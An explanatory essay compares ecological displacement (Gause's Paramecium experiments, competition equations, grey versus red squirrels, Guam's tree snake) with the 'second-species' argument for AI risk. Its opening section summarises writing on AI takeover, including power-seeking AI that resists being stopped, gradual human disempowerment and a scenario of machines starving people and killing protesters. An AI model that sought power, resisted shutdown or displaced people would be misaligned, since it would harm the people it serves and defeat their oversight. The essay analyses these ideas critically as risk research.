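# Displacement without intent in ecology and human history, and what it shows about AI risk

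## The argument that AI could displace people without meaning to

In ecology and human history, displacement occurs when a newcomer causes an established population to lose territory, livelihood or numbers, with extinction as the extreme case. The newcomer can be an animal, a people or a machine, and it can cause this loss without intending to. For example, farmers clear a forest to make fields, and the birds that nested there disappear. The established population, here the birds, is called the incumbent.

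Some writers on artificial intelligence see a warning in such cases. Their "second-species argument" is that people have displaced many species while pursuing other goals, and AI systems more capable than people might one day displace people in the same way.

### The argument and its versions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He argued that humanity's fate would depend on machines in the same way if they surpassed people in general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contains much more intelligent machines. In a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, he wrote that apes have "essentially no future" beyond what people allow them. In *AGI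 safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) coined the label "second species" for the fear that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from 2024 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), reduces the argument to three steps:

1. People dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because people have superior cognitive abilities.
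2. If another "species" appeared with cognitive abilities superior to those of people, people would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
3. AI will take over from people as the "species" with the greatest cognitive abilities.

The argument depends mostly on the step from superior ability to lost control, because a more able system might have no goals of its own, or good ones. Ngo argues for this step with four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned with human ones; and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach an objective. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims include what is good for people.

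Ngo is most confident that people will build such intelligent systems and least confident that the systems will be agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that his reasoning about AI goals may rely too much on human psychology. That doubt matters for any comparison with animals because, as he notes, people owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to their intelligence. That drive came from evolution, and whether training produces anything like it in an AI system is an open question.

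In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. On his account, catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. The machine pursues the objective they gave it and gives no weight to anything they forgot to mention. It does not need to become conscious or invent goals.

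The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith likes the species comparison but distrusts it. In a 2024 essay, he reduced it to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second and more powerful species, and one conclusion: "That's scary." His earlier and longer *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists problems with the comparison. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled what happened to mice, so it is debatable whether intelligence explains human dominance at all. He gives more weight to another difference, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He leaves open whether they will control enough of them.

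Carlsmith uses the chimpanzee comparison only as background, so rejecting it does not by itself answer the case for worrying about AI. His main argument has six premises, about incentives to build capable planning systems, the difficulty of aligning them and the likelihood that some would seek power. He used it to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

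### Hostile, indifferent and unknowing harm

None of these versions requires an AI that hates people. Harm is hostile when someone intends it, as when a gardener poisons slugs. It is indifferent when someone foresees it but does not intend it, as when the gardener knowingly paves over an ants' nest to build a patio. It is unknowing when the person who causes it does not foresee it, as when rain runs off the new patio and floods a neighbour's cellar.

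If displacement can happen without hostility, even excellent evidence that an AI system bears people no malice does not show that it is safe. Evaluators would also need to know what the system does when its objective requires land, money or electricity that people also need. But the possibility of harm without malice does not make such harm likely, and most things that bear people no malice never hurt them.

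A warning may prevent harm that someone causes unknowingly, but not harm they know about and are indifferent to. A gardener who learns that he has flooded a cellar may well dig a drain, but telling him that he has harmed ants changes nothing, because he already knew.

An AI system that starts out indifferent to people can become hostile to them. Carlsmith worries about systems that seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Such a system may have no reason to oppose people at first, but it gains one when they try to stop it. He contrasts this with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stay. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom similarly said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but failed because people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be even better at this.

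### One powerful system, or many competing ones

A single AI system, or a few acting together, could displace people without hostility if powerful enough to pursue an objective regardless of what people do. If the objective doesn't take people into account, they lose whatever the system can use. Bostrom's and Russell's warnings fit this scenario best. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that many species died out because people reshaped the Earth, and that an AI that reshaped it even more could leave an environment in which people can hardly survive.

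Displacement could also happen without any especially powerful or badly behaved system, if competition among many AI systems and the firms that run on them squeezes people out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, works this form out in detail. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought, which gives them a lasting incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

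If AI can do the work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind a rival that lets AI make its decisions. As wages shrink, people lose purchasing power and the leverage of a strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that gain from the change can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion. Nobody in this account coordinates a seizure of power. In the extreme case, people can no longer afford land, energy and raw materials because AI systems outbid them.

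*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar scenario. The paper sorts the ways AI could cause the death of nearly everyone by whether anybody intends to kill. In its unintentional scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, and most people starve. Machines later kill some violent protesters "as pests", but the famine does not depend on this hostility. The scenario is an answer to people who ask how such a thing could happen, but it is not evidence that it will.

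The two forms of displacement would need different safeguards. If the danger is one indifferent system, aligning that system removes it. If the danger is competition, owners would be under pressure to dispense with people even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they extend the word "alignment" to economies and states, meaning how well these satisfy what people want. In 2020 Ngo distinguished such structural arguments from his own and was unwilling to give them much credence until someone had explored them thoroughly. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a serious attempt to do that, though its case rests on reasoning about incentives rather than an observed instance of the whole process.

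### What makes a past case evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. This support can be strong or weak, and it usually does not make the conclusion certain. The entry's current version distinguishes using analogies to justify a conclusion from using them as a heuristic, or source of ideas. The comparison with gorillas is a good heuristic because it brings to mind a possibility that is easy to overlook. It has to meet a higher standard to count as evidence that the possibility is real for AI.

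Likeness of outcome does little to meet it. Suppose that cholera emptied one village and the closing of a mine emptied another. Anyone worried about a village with clean water and a failing mine should study the mining village and can ignore the cholera, although both places ended up equally empty. What makes a past case informative is that the mechanism which operated then could operate again, and that the conditions which allowed it are present again. A long list of vanished species adds nothing on this score if each vanished for a reason that has no counterpart in AI. (How often newcomers displace incumbents at all is a separate matter, and a list of victims cannot settle it.)

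Medical researchers face the same problem whenever they infer from rats to people. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on the methodology of animal extrapolation, divides the problem into two questions. The first is how the inference can be justified when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the result. The second is how anyone can establish that the animal is a suitable model while knowing so little about the human case. As a remedy, the paper proposes comparing the mechanisms in the two cases, a method called comparative process tracing. If a chemical causes tumours in rats because the rat's liver converts it into something toxic, researchers need to find out whether the human liver does the same, and they can ignore differences such as fur and tails that don't affect the process.

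A difficulty remains, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle and which Trott discusses for research on language models in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good guide to people, researchers must already know a good deal about people, and if they knew enough, they would not need the rats. The problem is harder with AI, because the systems in question do not yet exist in the form that the argument supposes. Past displacements can therefore support, at most, the conditional conclusion that if AI systems come to stand in a certain relation to people, a particular mechanism of displacement could operate.

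Five questions bring out the relations that matter, and they apply equally to a protozoan, a rat, a settler and a power loom.

1. By what route did the newcomer do harm? It may kill incumbents, eat their food, occupy their land, bring disease or undercut their prices. Some routes pass through the carrying capacity of an environment, which is the population size that it can sustain. Farmland under solar panels feeds fewer people, though no panel attacks anyone.

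2. Did the newcomer need the incumbent? A newcomer that depends on something only the incumbent supplies has a reason to keep it alive, if not to treat it well. Kulveit and colleagues remark that even the most abhorrent regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Loss of this protection is a familiar theme in the wider debate. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, six speakers argue that people will cease to contribute anything necessary and that AI will succeed them.

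3. Could the incumbent move, or live another way? Ecologists speak of a population's niche, meaning the conditions and resources it needs and how it uses them. An animal with a broad niche can switch to other food when a competitor arrives, and a worker with several skills can change trades. Where the newcomer can do everything the incumbent can, and do it better, there may be nothing to switch to.

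4. How fast was the change compared with adaptation? Animals adapt by evolution over generations, or faster if they can learn. People retrain and pass laws, which takes years. Training a human expert also takes years, Kulveit and colleagues point out, while copying an AI system costs only the computing power to run it.

5. Who could have stopped it, and at what cost? The gorillas could not. People, by contrast, are making the newcomer themselves, and Bostrom counts this first move as their one advantage. But a power to stop is worth less when whoever uses it loses out to rivals who carry on, which is what Kulveit and colleagues expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds their scenario too smooth. All its feedback makes matters worse, he objects, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening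 to them, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that economic pressure would wear it down. Their disagreement with Jedlička is thus over how much organised opposition can achieve against a newcomer that pays, and on that the peoples of the Americas and the English weavers, who both resisted, left a good deal of evidence.

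## Gause's protozoa: two species living on one food

In Moscow in the early 1930s, the biologist G. F. Gause put two species of single-celled animal in glass tubes with a shared food supply. One species dwindled away, although neither attacked the other. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which one population eliminates another that depends on the same limiting resource in the same way. A limiting resource is one whose scarcity stops a population from growing.

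Ecologists usually trace the idea to the American ornithologist Joseph Grinnell, who in 1904 was trying to explain where chestnut-backed chickadees live along the Pacific coast. As Lobry (2025) recounts in *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*, Grinnell thought that one of two species with similar food habits would eventually crowd out the other. He expected the would-be invader to lose, because the resident species had had longer to adapt to local conditions.

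### Two species on one food

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause wanted an experiment simple enough to show why one species wins, but his early attempts, on oatmeal broth, were too complicated. In one broth, a protozoan called Stylonychia strongly suppressed Paramecium, a slipper-shaped cell that eats bacteria. In a slightly richer broth with different bacteria, Paramecium suppressed Stylonychia.

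So he standardised the food. He grew a single kind of bacterium on a solid medium, took off a fixed amount each day with a platinum loop, and stirred it into a salt solution in which the bacteria could not multiply. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres of this liquid at 26°C and started with twenty individuals of each species. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge until the animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh food. Every second day he also rinsed the animals in clean salt solution so that their waste did not build up. To estimate their numbers, he stirred the tube, counted the animals in a tenth of its contents and discarded that sample.

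The main competition was between *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*. An individual *P. aurelia* has about 0.4 times the volume of a *P. caudatum*, so Gause compared total volumes as well as numbers. When each species grew alone in his best-controlled series, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When he doubled the food, they reached 195 and 137, which is good evidence that food had limited their growth.

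In the mixed tubes both species increased at first, and *P. caudatum* did slightly better than it had alone. By the fifth day there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the two together ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, almost exactly what the tube could support. From then on, either species could increase only if the other declined. According to the counts in the appendix to *The Struggle for Existence*, *P. caudatum* fell from 25 per sample on day 3 to 12 on day 10, 3 on day 15 and none on day 16, when there were 220 *P. aurelia*.

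Gause wrote that one species always displaced the other completely, but in his counts *P. caudatum* declined steeply in all three series and reached zero in only one. Even that zero came from samples of a tenth of each tube, so survivors could have been missed. The tubes with double food still had 9 *P. caudatum* per sample on day 16, when the record stops. In an earlier series, in a less suitable salt solution, the count fell from a peak of 124 to 20 by day 25.

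Gause attributed the decline of *P. caudatum* partly to his method of counting, which removed a tenth of both populations each day. If the species had bred equally fast, each would have made up its loss and their proportions would have stayed the same. But *P. aurelia* could multiply at 1.12 per day and *P. caudatum* at only 0.79. Each day, *P. aurelia* therefore made up its loss and also took some of the food *P. caudatum* needed to recover, and these small gains were enough to cause the decline.

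The advantage depended on the conditions. Gause thought that *P. aurelia* bred faster because it better tolerated the waste of the bacterium he used as food. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* bred faster, but *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. Either could win, depending on which ability mattered more. Thomas Park found something similar in flour beetles in 1954. *An axiomatic theory for interaction between species in ecology* reports that one of his two beetle species always eliminated the other. Temperature and humidity usually determined which species won, but under intermediate conditions the winner was a matter of chance.

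### The pairing in which both survived

*P. aurelia* did not displace every rival. In a later review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause described growing it with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, on a mixture of bacteria and yeast. The bacteria floated in the upper liquid, where *P. aurelia* was the more active feeder, and the yeast sank to the bottom, where *P. bursaria* was. Both species persisted, and when their proportions were disturbed, they returned to the same balance, within certain limits.

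Either species could live anywhere in the tube, but competition pushed each towards the part where it fed best. Ecologists distinguish a species' fundamental niche, which covers all the conditions its body can tolerate, from its realised niche, the part that remains open to it among competitors and predators (Hamilton 2025, *Scaling the human niche*). *P. bursaria* survived with a smaller realised niche than it would have had alone. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows the same result for *P. caudatum*, which lived on beside *P. bursaria* but died out beside *P. aurelia*.

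Later experiments complicate this explanation. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that neither *P. aurelia* nor *P. caudatum* can grow on yeast, and concluded that bacteria had contaminated Gause's yeast cultures. They were criticising different experiments, in which *Paramecium* preyed on yeast, but their finding makes it less certain what the animals in the shared tubes were eating. *P. bursaria* may also have survived because it carries green algae inside its cell, which can supply it with sugars. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports experiments that paired it with two other bacteria-eating protozoa. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when it had lost them. Either yeast on the bottom or algae in the cell would have helped *P. bursaria* by providing food that its rival did not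 use up.

### The equations of competition

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra and the American scientist Alfred Lotka had already worked out what should happen when two populations compete. Their equations, in modern notation, are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which they change over time.
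- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each population would multiply if it had unlimited room.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the sizes at which each population levels off when alone.
- α₁₂ is the competition coefficient for the effect of species 2 on species 1. It measures how much one individual of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one more individual of species 1. At 0.5, two of the rivals crowd species 1 as much as one of its own kind. α₂₁ is the same measure for the effect of species 1 on species 2.

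The expression in brackets is the room a population has left. The population grows when the expression is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

To find out which species survives, suppose species 1 has reached its carrying capacity and a few individuals of species 2 arrive. N₂ is then close to zero and N₁ equals K₁, so the room left for species 2 is K₂ − α₂₁K₁. Species 2 can increase only if this is positive, so α₂₁ must be smaller than K₂/K₁. By the same reasoning, a few individuals of species 1 can increase among an established population of species 2 only if α₁₂ is smaller than K₁/K₂.

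If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist. If only one holds, the species that can increase when rare excludes the other. If neither holds, whichever species becomes numerous first excludes the other.

Suppose the first species has a carrying capacity of 100, the second has a carrying capacity of 80, and both competition coefficients are 0.9. If a few individuals of the second species arrive among 100 of the first, the room left for them is 80 − 0.9 × 100, or −10, so they die out. If a few of the first arrive among 80 of the second, the room left for them is 100 − 0.9 × 80, or 28, so they increase. The first species therefore excludes the second.

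With both coefficients at 0.5, each species can increase when it is rare. Their numbers stop changing when neither has room left, which means N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 80. This happens at 80 of the first species and 40 of the second.

| Both competition coefficients | First species settles at | Second species settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |

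The weaker species declines well before it faces extinction. At 0.5 it survives but has lost 40 individuals, half its former number. This already counts as displacement, although ecologists would rightly call it stable coexistence.

Gause's figures lie exactly on the border between exclusion and coexistence. He estimated the coefficients, 1.64 and 0.61, from how much each species ate, and they equal the ratios of the two carrying capacities, 105/64 and 64/105. With those values, the equations leave a mixture unchanged once it is using all the food. Removing a tenth of the culture each day decided the outcome by opening vacancies, which the faster breeder filled first. This suggests that turnover matters as well as overlap, because a competitor with a small advantage needs a steady supply of vacancies to use it.

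### When a competitor can be tolerated

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous with his *Science* essay *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), which states it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." According to *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria* (2012), he chose a vague wording on purpose, because ecologists did not yet know the principle's exact limits. He also explained that if two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and make their living in the same way, the better competitor will eventually displace the other entirely.

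Hardin supported this with a calculation about compound growth. If one species doubles 1.01 times in the time another doubles once, the ratio of the slower species' numbers to the faster's halves every 100 periods and approaches zero. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) makes the good objection that this assumes exponential growth, and that species can coexist without it. A species' share can also fall while its numbers grow, just as a shop in a growing town can lose market share while selling more every year, so exclusion requires something to be scarce.

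In the early 1980s David Tilman, another American ecologist, built a theory of competition around the limiting resource. Each species has a level of that resource, written R* ("R star"), at which births balance deaths. Above it the population grows and uses up more of the resource, and below it the population shrinks. If two species compete for one resource, the one with the lower R* keeps growing until it has reduced the resource below the other's R*, and the other declines. The winner is therefore the species that can persist on the least, which may not be the one that grows fastest when food is plentiful.

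A simple model shows the difference. A species' birth rate is gR/(k + R), where R is the amount of food, g is the highest possible birth rate and k is the amount of food at which births reach half that rate. If the death rate is m, births and deaths balance at R* = mk/(g − m). Suppose a fast breeder has g = 1.1 and k = 10, and a frugal species has g = 0.5 and k = 2. When both die at a rate of 0.1, the fast breeder needs a food level of 1 and the frugal species only 0.5, so the frugal species wins. If the death rate rises to 0.4, the fast breeder needs 5.7 and the frugal species 8, so the fast breeder wins. Removing animals more often, as Gause did every day, raises the death rate and can change which species survives.

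Tilman's approach is practical because researchers can measure R* for each species on its own and then predict the result of competition between them. The experiments with *P. bursaria* and its algae agreed with such predictions.

Few species are complete competitors, so it matters how different they must be to live together. The ecologist Peter Chesson gave a general answer in 2000: niche differences must outweigh differences in competitive ability. Niche differences make each species hold back its own growth more than its rival's, which helps whichever of them has become rare. A difference in ability helps the same species all the time. If ρ (rho) is the overlap between the niches, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap, and κ₁/κ₂ (kappa) is the ratio of the species' competitive abilities, they coexist when

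ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

The two coefficients are equal in the worked example, so the overlap equals the coefficient and the ratio of abilities is 100/80, or 1.25. With an overlap of 0.5, species can coexist up to a ratio of 2, so the weaker one survives. With an overlap of 0.9, the limit is 1.11, so the weaker one dies out.

Two species with nearly equal carrying capacities can therefore coexist if their ways of life differ slightly, but the more unequal the capacities are, the less the species can have in common. If the first species had a carrying capacity of 1,000 instead of 100, the ratio would be 12.5 and the second could survive only with an overlap below 0.08, so a somewhat different diet would help it little.

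### The paradox of the plankton

Dozens of species of drifting algae can live together in the well-mixed water of a lake or sea, although they all need light and much the same nutrients. In summer those nutrients become very scarce, so competition should be intense and soon leave only a few species. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton, and ecologists have proposed several explanations for it.

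One explanation is that conditions change too quickly. Gause's *P. caudatum* took sixteen days to disappear at a constant temperature, and the light, warmth and nutrients in a lake seldom stay constant that long. If cool weather favours one alga and warm weather another, neither may have time to eliminate the other. But if one species is better on average, these interruptions only delay exclusion. Chesson's work showed that fluctuations can preserve both species indefinitely when each gains enough in its good periods to last through its bad ones, for instance by leaving resting cells in the mud.

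Another possibility is that small grazing animals concentrate on whichever alga is most common, which keeps it from becoming numerous enough to starve the rest. Grazers that ate every species equally would help less, because they would raise all the death rates together. As the example of the fast breeder and the frugal one shows, that can change which species survives without allowing both to survive.

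Different algae may also run short of different nutrients, such as phosphorus for one and nitrogen for another. A review of microbial competition, *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes*, explains that species can coexist when each has a different limiting nutrient, provided there is enough of each nutrient for the species that specialises in it. This surely explains some of the diversity, but probably not all of it, since simple versions of the theory allow no more species than there are limiting resources in a steady environment.

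*Struggle for Existence* (2018), a paper on models of natural selection, lists further proposals. Three species might form a circle in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, or species might be so evenly matched that none has an advantage.

Similar doubts arise on land. In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) reported that closely related Arctic plants with extremely similar needs often grow side by side, because the harsh physical environment matters more there than competition. P. J. den Boer went further in a 1986 review cited by Lobry, arguing that closely related species share habitats more often than they would by chance, and that ecologists might as well speak of a "coexistence principle".

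The mathematics still holds wherever its assumptions do, but they may seldom hold. *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle* (2012) presents a model in which two species coexist on one limiting resource in a uniform habitat, and proposes a stricter wording of the principle to allow for it. According to the paper, these stricter conditions very rarely occur in nature. The reasoning can also become circular. When two species coexist, a defender of the principle can always say that their niches must differ somehow, but the principle explains nothing unless someone then finds the difference and tests it. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), an early reply to Hardin, warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead researchers to neglect important evidence.

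### What the principle predicts

The principle predicts that if two populations depend on one limiting resource in the same way, in a steady environment with no refuge, one of them will disappear. This holds whatever the populations are and whatever their attitudes to each other. The principle applies to an imported squirrel or an AI system only if the newcomer uses a resource that also limits the incumbent.

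The principle alone does not determine which population will survive, or how long the other will last. Gause's experiment also cannot show that newcomers have an advantage, because he put both species in the tubes on the same day and in equal numbers. It does show that one species can displace another without hostility, foresight or intelligence on either side.

1. *By what route did the harm come?* *P. aurelia* ate the bacteria that *P. caudatum* needed to replace its losses.

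2. *Did the winner need the loser?* No. *P. aurelia* reached a higher number alone than in company.

3. *Could the loser move, or live another way?* There was nowhere to go in a stirred tube with one kind of food. Where the tube held a second food supply, *P. bursaria* was able to survive.

4. *How fast was the change compared with adaptation?* It took a little over two weeks. Gause also used pure lines, each descended from a single ancestor, so natural selection had very little variation to work on.

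5. *Who could have stopped it?* The animals could not, but Gause could have done so cheaply. He might have added a second food, or put *P. caudatum* back as fast as it disappeared.

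## Squirrels, snakes and rats: what invasive species do to natives

Gause's two species affected each other mainly by competing for food. In the wild, a newcomer may also carry diseases, hunt the species already there or have no predators in its new home. Ecologists have studied these effects most closely in invasive species, which people bring to a new region, where they spread and do harm. Grey squirrels in Britain displaced red squirrels by competing with them for food and infecting them with a virus. Brown tree snakes ate nearly all the forest birds on Guam, an island in the western Pacific.

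### Grey squirrels and red squirrels

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, people released North American grey squirrels at a few sites in Britain. There are now more than two million, according to *Effects of conservation management of landscapes and vertebrate communities on Lyme borreliosis*, a 2017 review. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus*, a 2014 study, estimates that about 160,000 native red squirrels are left in the United Kingdom, three quarters of them in Scotland.

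Red squirrels had already almost died out once in Scotland, in the eighteenth century, when people cut down much of the woodland and the climate was colder. *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* recounts how people then restocked Scotland from England and Scandinavia. Reds reached their widest range around 1900 and declined steeply from the 1920s. A fall in their numbers alone is therefore weak evidence against the greys. Local evidence is stronger. *Disease threats posed by alien species* (Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, 2005) reports that reds invariably decline after greys colonise an area.

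Red and grey squirrels both live in woodland and eat tree seeds, so competition seemed enough to explain the reds' decline. In the 1980s researchers identified a poxvirus in red squirrels. It causes ulcers around the mouth and eyes, and an infected red usually dies within about two weeks. Greys carry the same virus, make antibodies to it and rarely look ill. Few biologists thought the virus was important, because they seldom came across a sick red.

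*Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease* (Tompkins, White and Boots, 2003) tested that judgement with a mathematical model. Its five equations track the numbers of healthy and infected reds, and of healthy, infected and immune greys. Births fall as squirrels of either species become more numerous, and the virus can pass between any two squirrels that meet. The greys took about 15 years to replace the reds through competition alone, and about 7 when the model also included the virus. Only the version with the virus matched the speed of replacement in the field.

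The model also explained why people had overlooked the disease. Only about 2.5 percent of the greys were infected at any moment, and reds died too quickly for many sick ones to be seen at once. REF's *Mathematical modelling drives conservation efforts and policy to prevent squirrelpox spread*, an account by two of the universities involved in the work, describes how Scottish conservation bodies then began trapping greys to contain the virus.

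Some of the model's assumptions turned out to be wrong. It assumed that greys were immune for life after one infection, but when researchers trapped greys every month in a botanical garden near Liverpool, about 25 percent were carrying the virus at any time, and many caught it repeatedly. Howell, White and colleagues rebuilt the model to allow for reinfection in *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion* (2024), and estimated that the virus spreads about four times as readily among reds as among greys. In both versions of the model, greys replaced reds much faster with the virus than without it.

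### How the virus and competition worked together

In 2008 the virus reached a protected population of red squirrels at Formby, on the coast north of Liverpool, and cut it by 90 percent. The outbreak then died out, and the reds were able to return to their earlier density because wardens were keeping greys out. Elsewhere, greys moved into the empty woods and made the loss permanent.

Gause's daily sampling had similarly opened vacancies for the faster breeder to fill, although he removed both species equally and the virus kills almost only reds. (European settlers in the Americas after 1492 also brought diseases to which they were less vulnerable than the people already living there.)

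In the competition equations, greys replace reds even without the virus. Howell and colleagues assume that a square kilometre of mixed, mostly broadleaf woodland can support 60 reds or 80 greys. Each grey limits the reds as much as 1.6 more reds would, and each red limits the greys as much as 0.61 more greys would. If a few greys arrive among 60 reds, the room left for greys is 80 − 0.61 × 60, or about 43, so they increase. For a few reds among 80 greys, the room left is 60 − 1.6 × 80, or −68, so they die out.

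In conifer forest, the same calculation favours reds. The model allows 23 reds or 10 greys per square kilometre there. Greys arriving among 23 reds have room for 10 − 0.61 × 23, or about −4, so they can't establish themselves, while a few reds among 10 greys have room for 23 − 1.6 × 10, or 7, so they can increase. Conifers also protect reds from the disease, because the virus needs about 32 reds per square kilometre to keep circulating among them, more than the 23 that conifer forest supports. This fits the observation by Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003), in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, that some reds have persisted for long periods beside greys in mainly coniferous forest.

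The survival of reds also depends on the size of their refuge. Howell and colleagues simulated a chequerboard of conifer and mixed woodland. When the squares were 2 kilometres wide, greys replaced reds everywhere. When they were 5 kilometres wide, reds survived in every conifer square without the virus, but with it they survived only in the corner squares, which had fewer grey neighbours. In a conifer block 10 kilometres wide, reds survived with or without the virus. So the virus mostly speeds up a replacement that competition would have completed anyway, but in a small refuge it can wipe out reds that would otherwise have survived.

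Field data suggest an even larger effect. Rushton and colleagues compared Norfolk and Cumbria, where greys carried the virus, with places in Scotland and Italy where they reportedly did not. Reds lost ground 17 to 25 times faster where the virus was present. The virus may not account for the whole difference, because these regions differ in other ways and the researchers measured area lost per year rather than how long greys took to replace reds in one wood. Reds also declined in the places without the virus, which suggests that competition alone can displace them, but slowly.

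### The return of the pine marten

The pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel, eats both red and grey squirrels. By the twentieth century people had almost eliminated it from Britain and Ireland, so the greys arrived in woods with few martens. Legal protection in the 1970s and 1980s allowed the marten to recover.

Twining, Lawton and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, compared surveys of Ireland from 2007, 2012 and 2019. Over those twelve years the marten's range grew by 205 percent and the red squirrel's by 52 percent, while the grey's shrank by 41 percent. Greys disappeared from 85 percent of the 10-kilometre-wide map squares they had shared with martens in 2007.

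Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues put out 223 feeding boxes in Scotland with sticky strips that collected hair, and used DNA from the hair to identify 42 pine martens (*The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, 2018). Grey squirrels were much less likely to live where martens were most active, and red squirrels were more likely to live there.

The probable reason is that reds evolved alongside martens and greys did not. University of Galway's *Red squirrels show survival tactics in the face of native predator* reports that reds detect martens and change their behaviour in response. But *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions* reports that martens make reds scarcer in commercial conifer plantations, the habitat that shelters reds from greys. For Northern Ireland, the most recent figures, in Ulster Wildlife's *Pine marten resurgence as presence almost doubles across Northern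 Ireland*, show only a slight fall in greys since 2017 and no clear change in reds. Another survey of the whole island began in 2026, according to Vincent Wildlife Trust's *2026 All-Ireland Squirrel and Pine Marten Survey*.

All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody assigned martens to woods at random, but the timing, the geography and the squirrels' behaviour fit together well. The grey squirrel's superiority therefore depended partly on people having removed martens, which greys were bad at avoiding.

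### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake, a good climber that hunts at night, reached Guam by accident shortly after the Second World War and spread across the island over the next few decades. Ten of Guam's 12 native forest bird species have disappeared from the island, leaving only the Micronesian starling and the Mariana swiftlet. According to Island Conservation (2026), a charity that removes invasive species from islands, six of the ten survive elsewhere, two are extinct everywhere (one of them a subspecies) and two died out in the wild (again including a subspecies). Several native lizards and bats also disappeared.

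For years nobody knew why the birds were vanishing, and researchers suspected disease or pesticides. Savidge pointed out in her doctoral thesis, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna* (1986), that bird numbers had stayed fairly stable on nearby islands. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987), she showed that the birds had retreated as the snake advanced. She also set traps baited with live birds. Snakes took many of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild birds were still doing well. Each piece of evidence is circumstantial, but together they are convincing, because a disease or a pesticide would have had to spread across the island with the snake to produce the same pattern.

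A predator that eats most of its prey usually goes hungry, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. This did not happen on Guam because the snakes could also live on small lizards, which were plentiful, so they stayed numerous while they ate the last of the birds. The newcomer's need for food therefore did not protect any particular species it ate.

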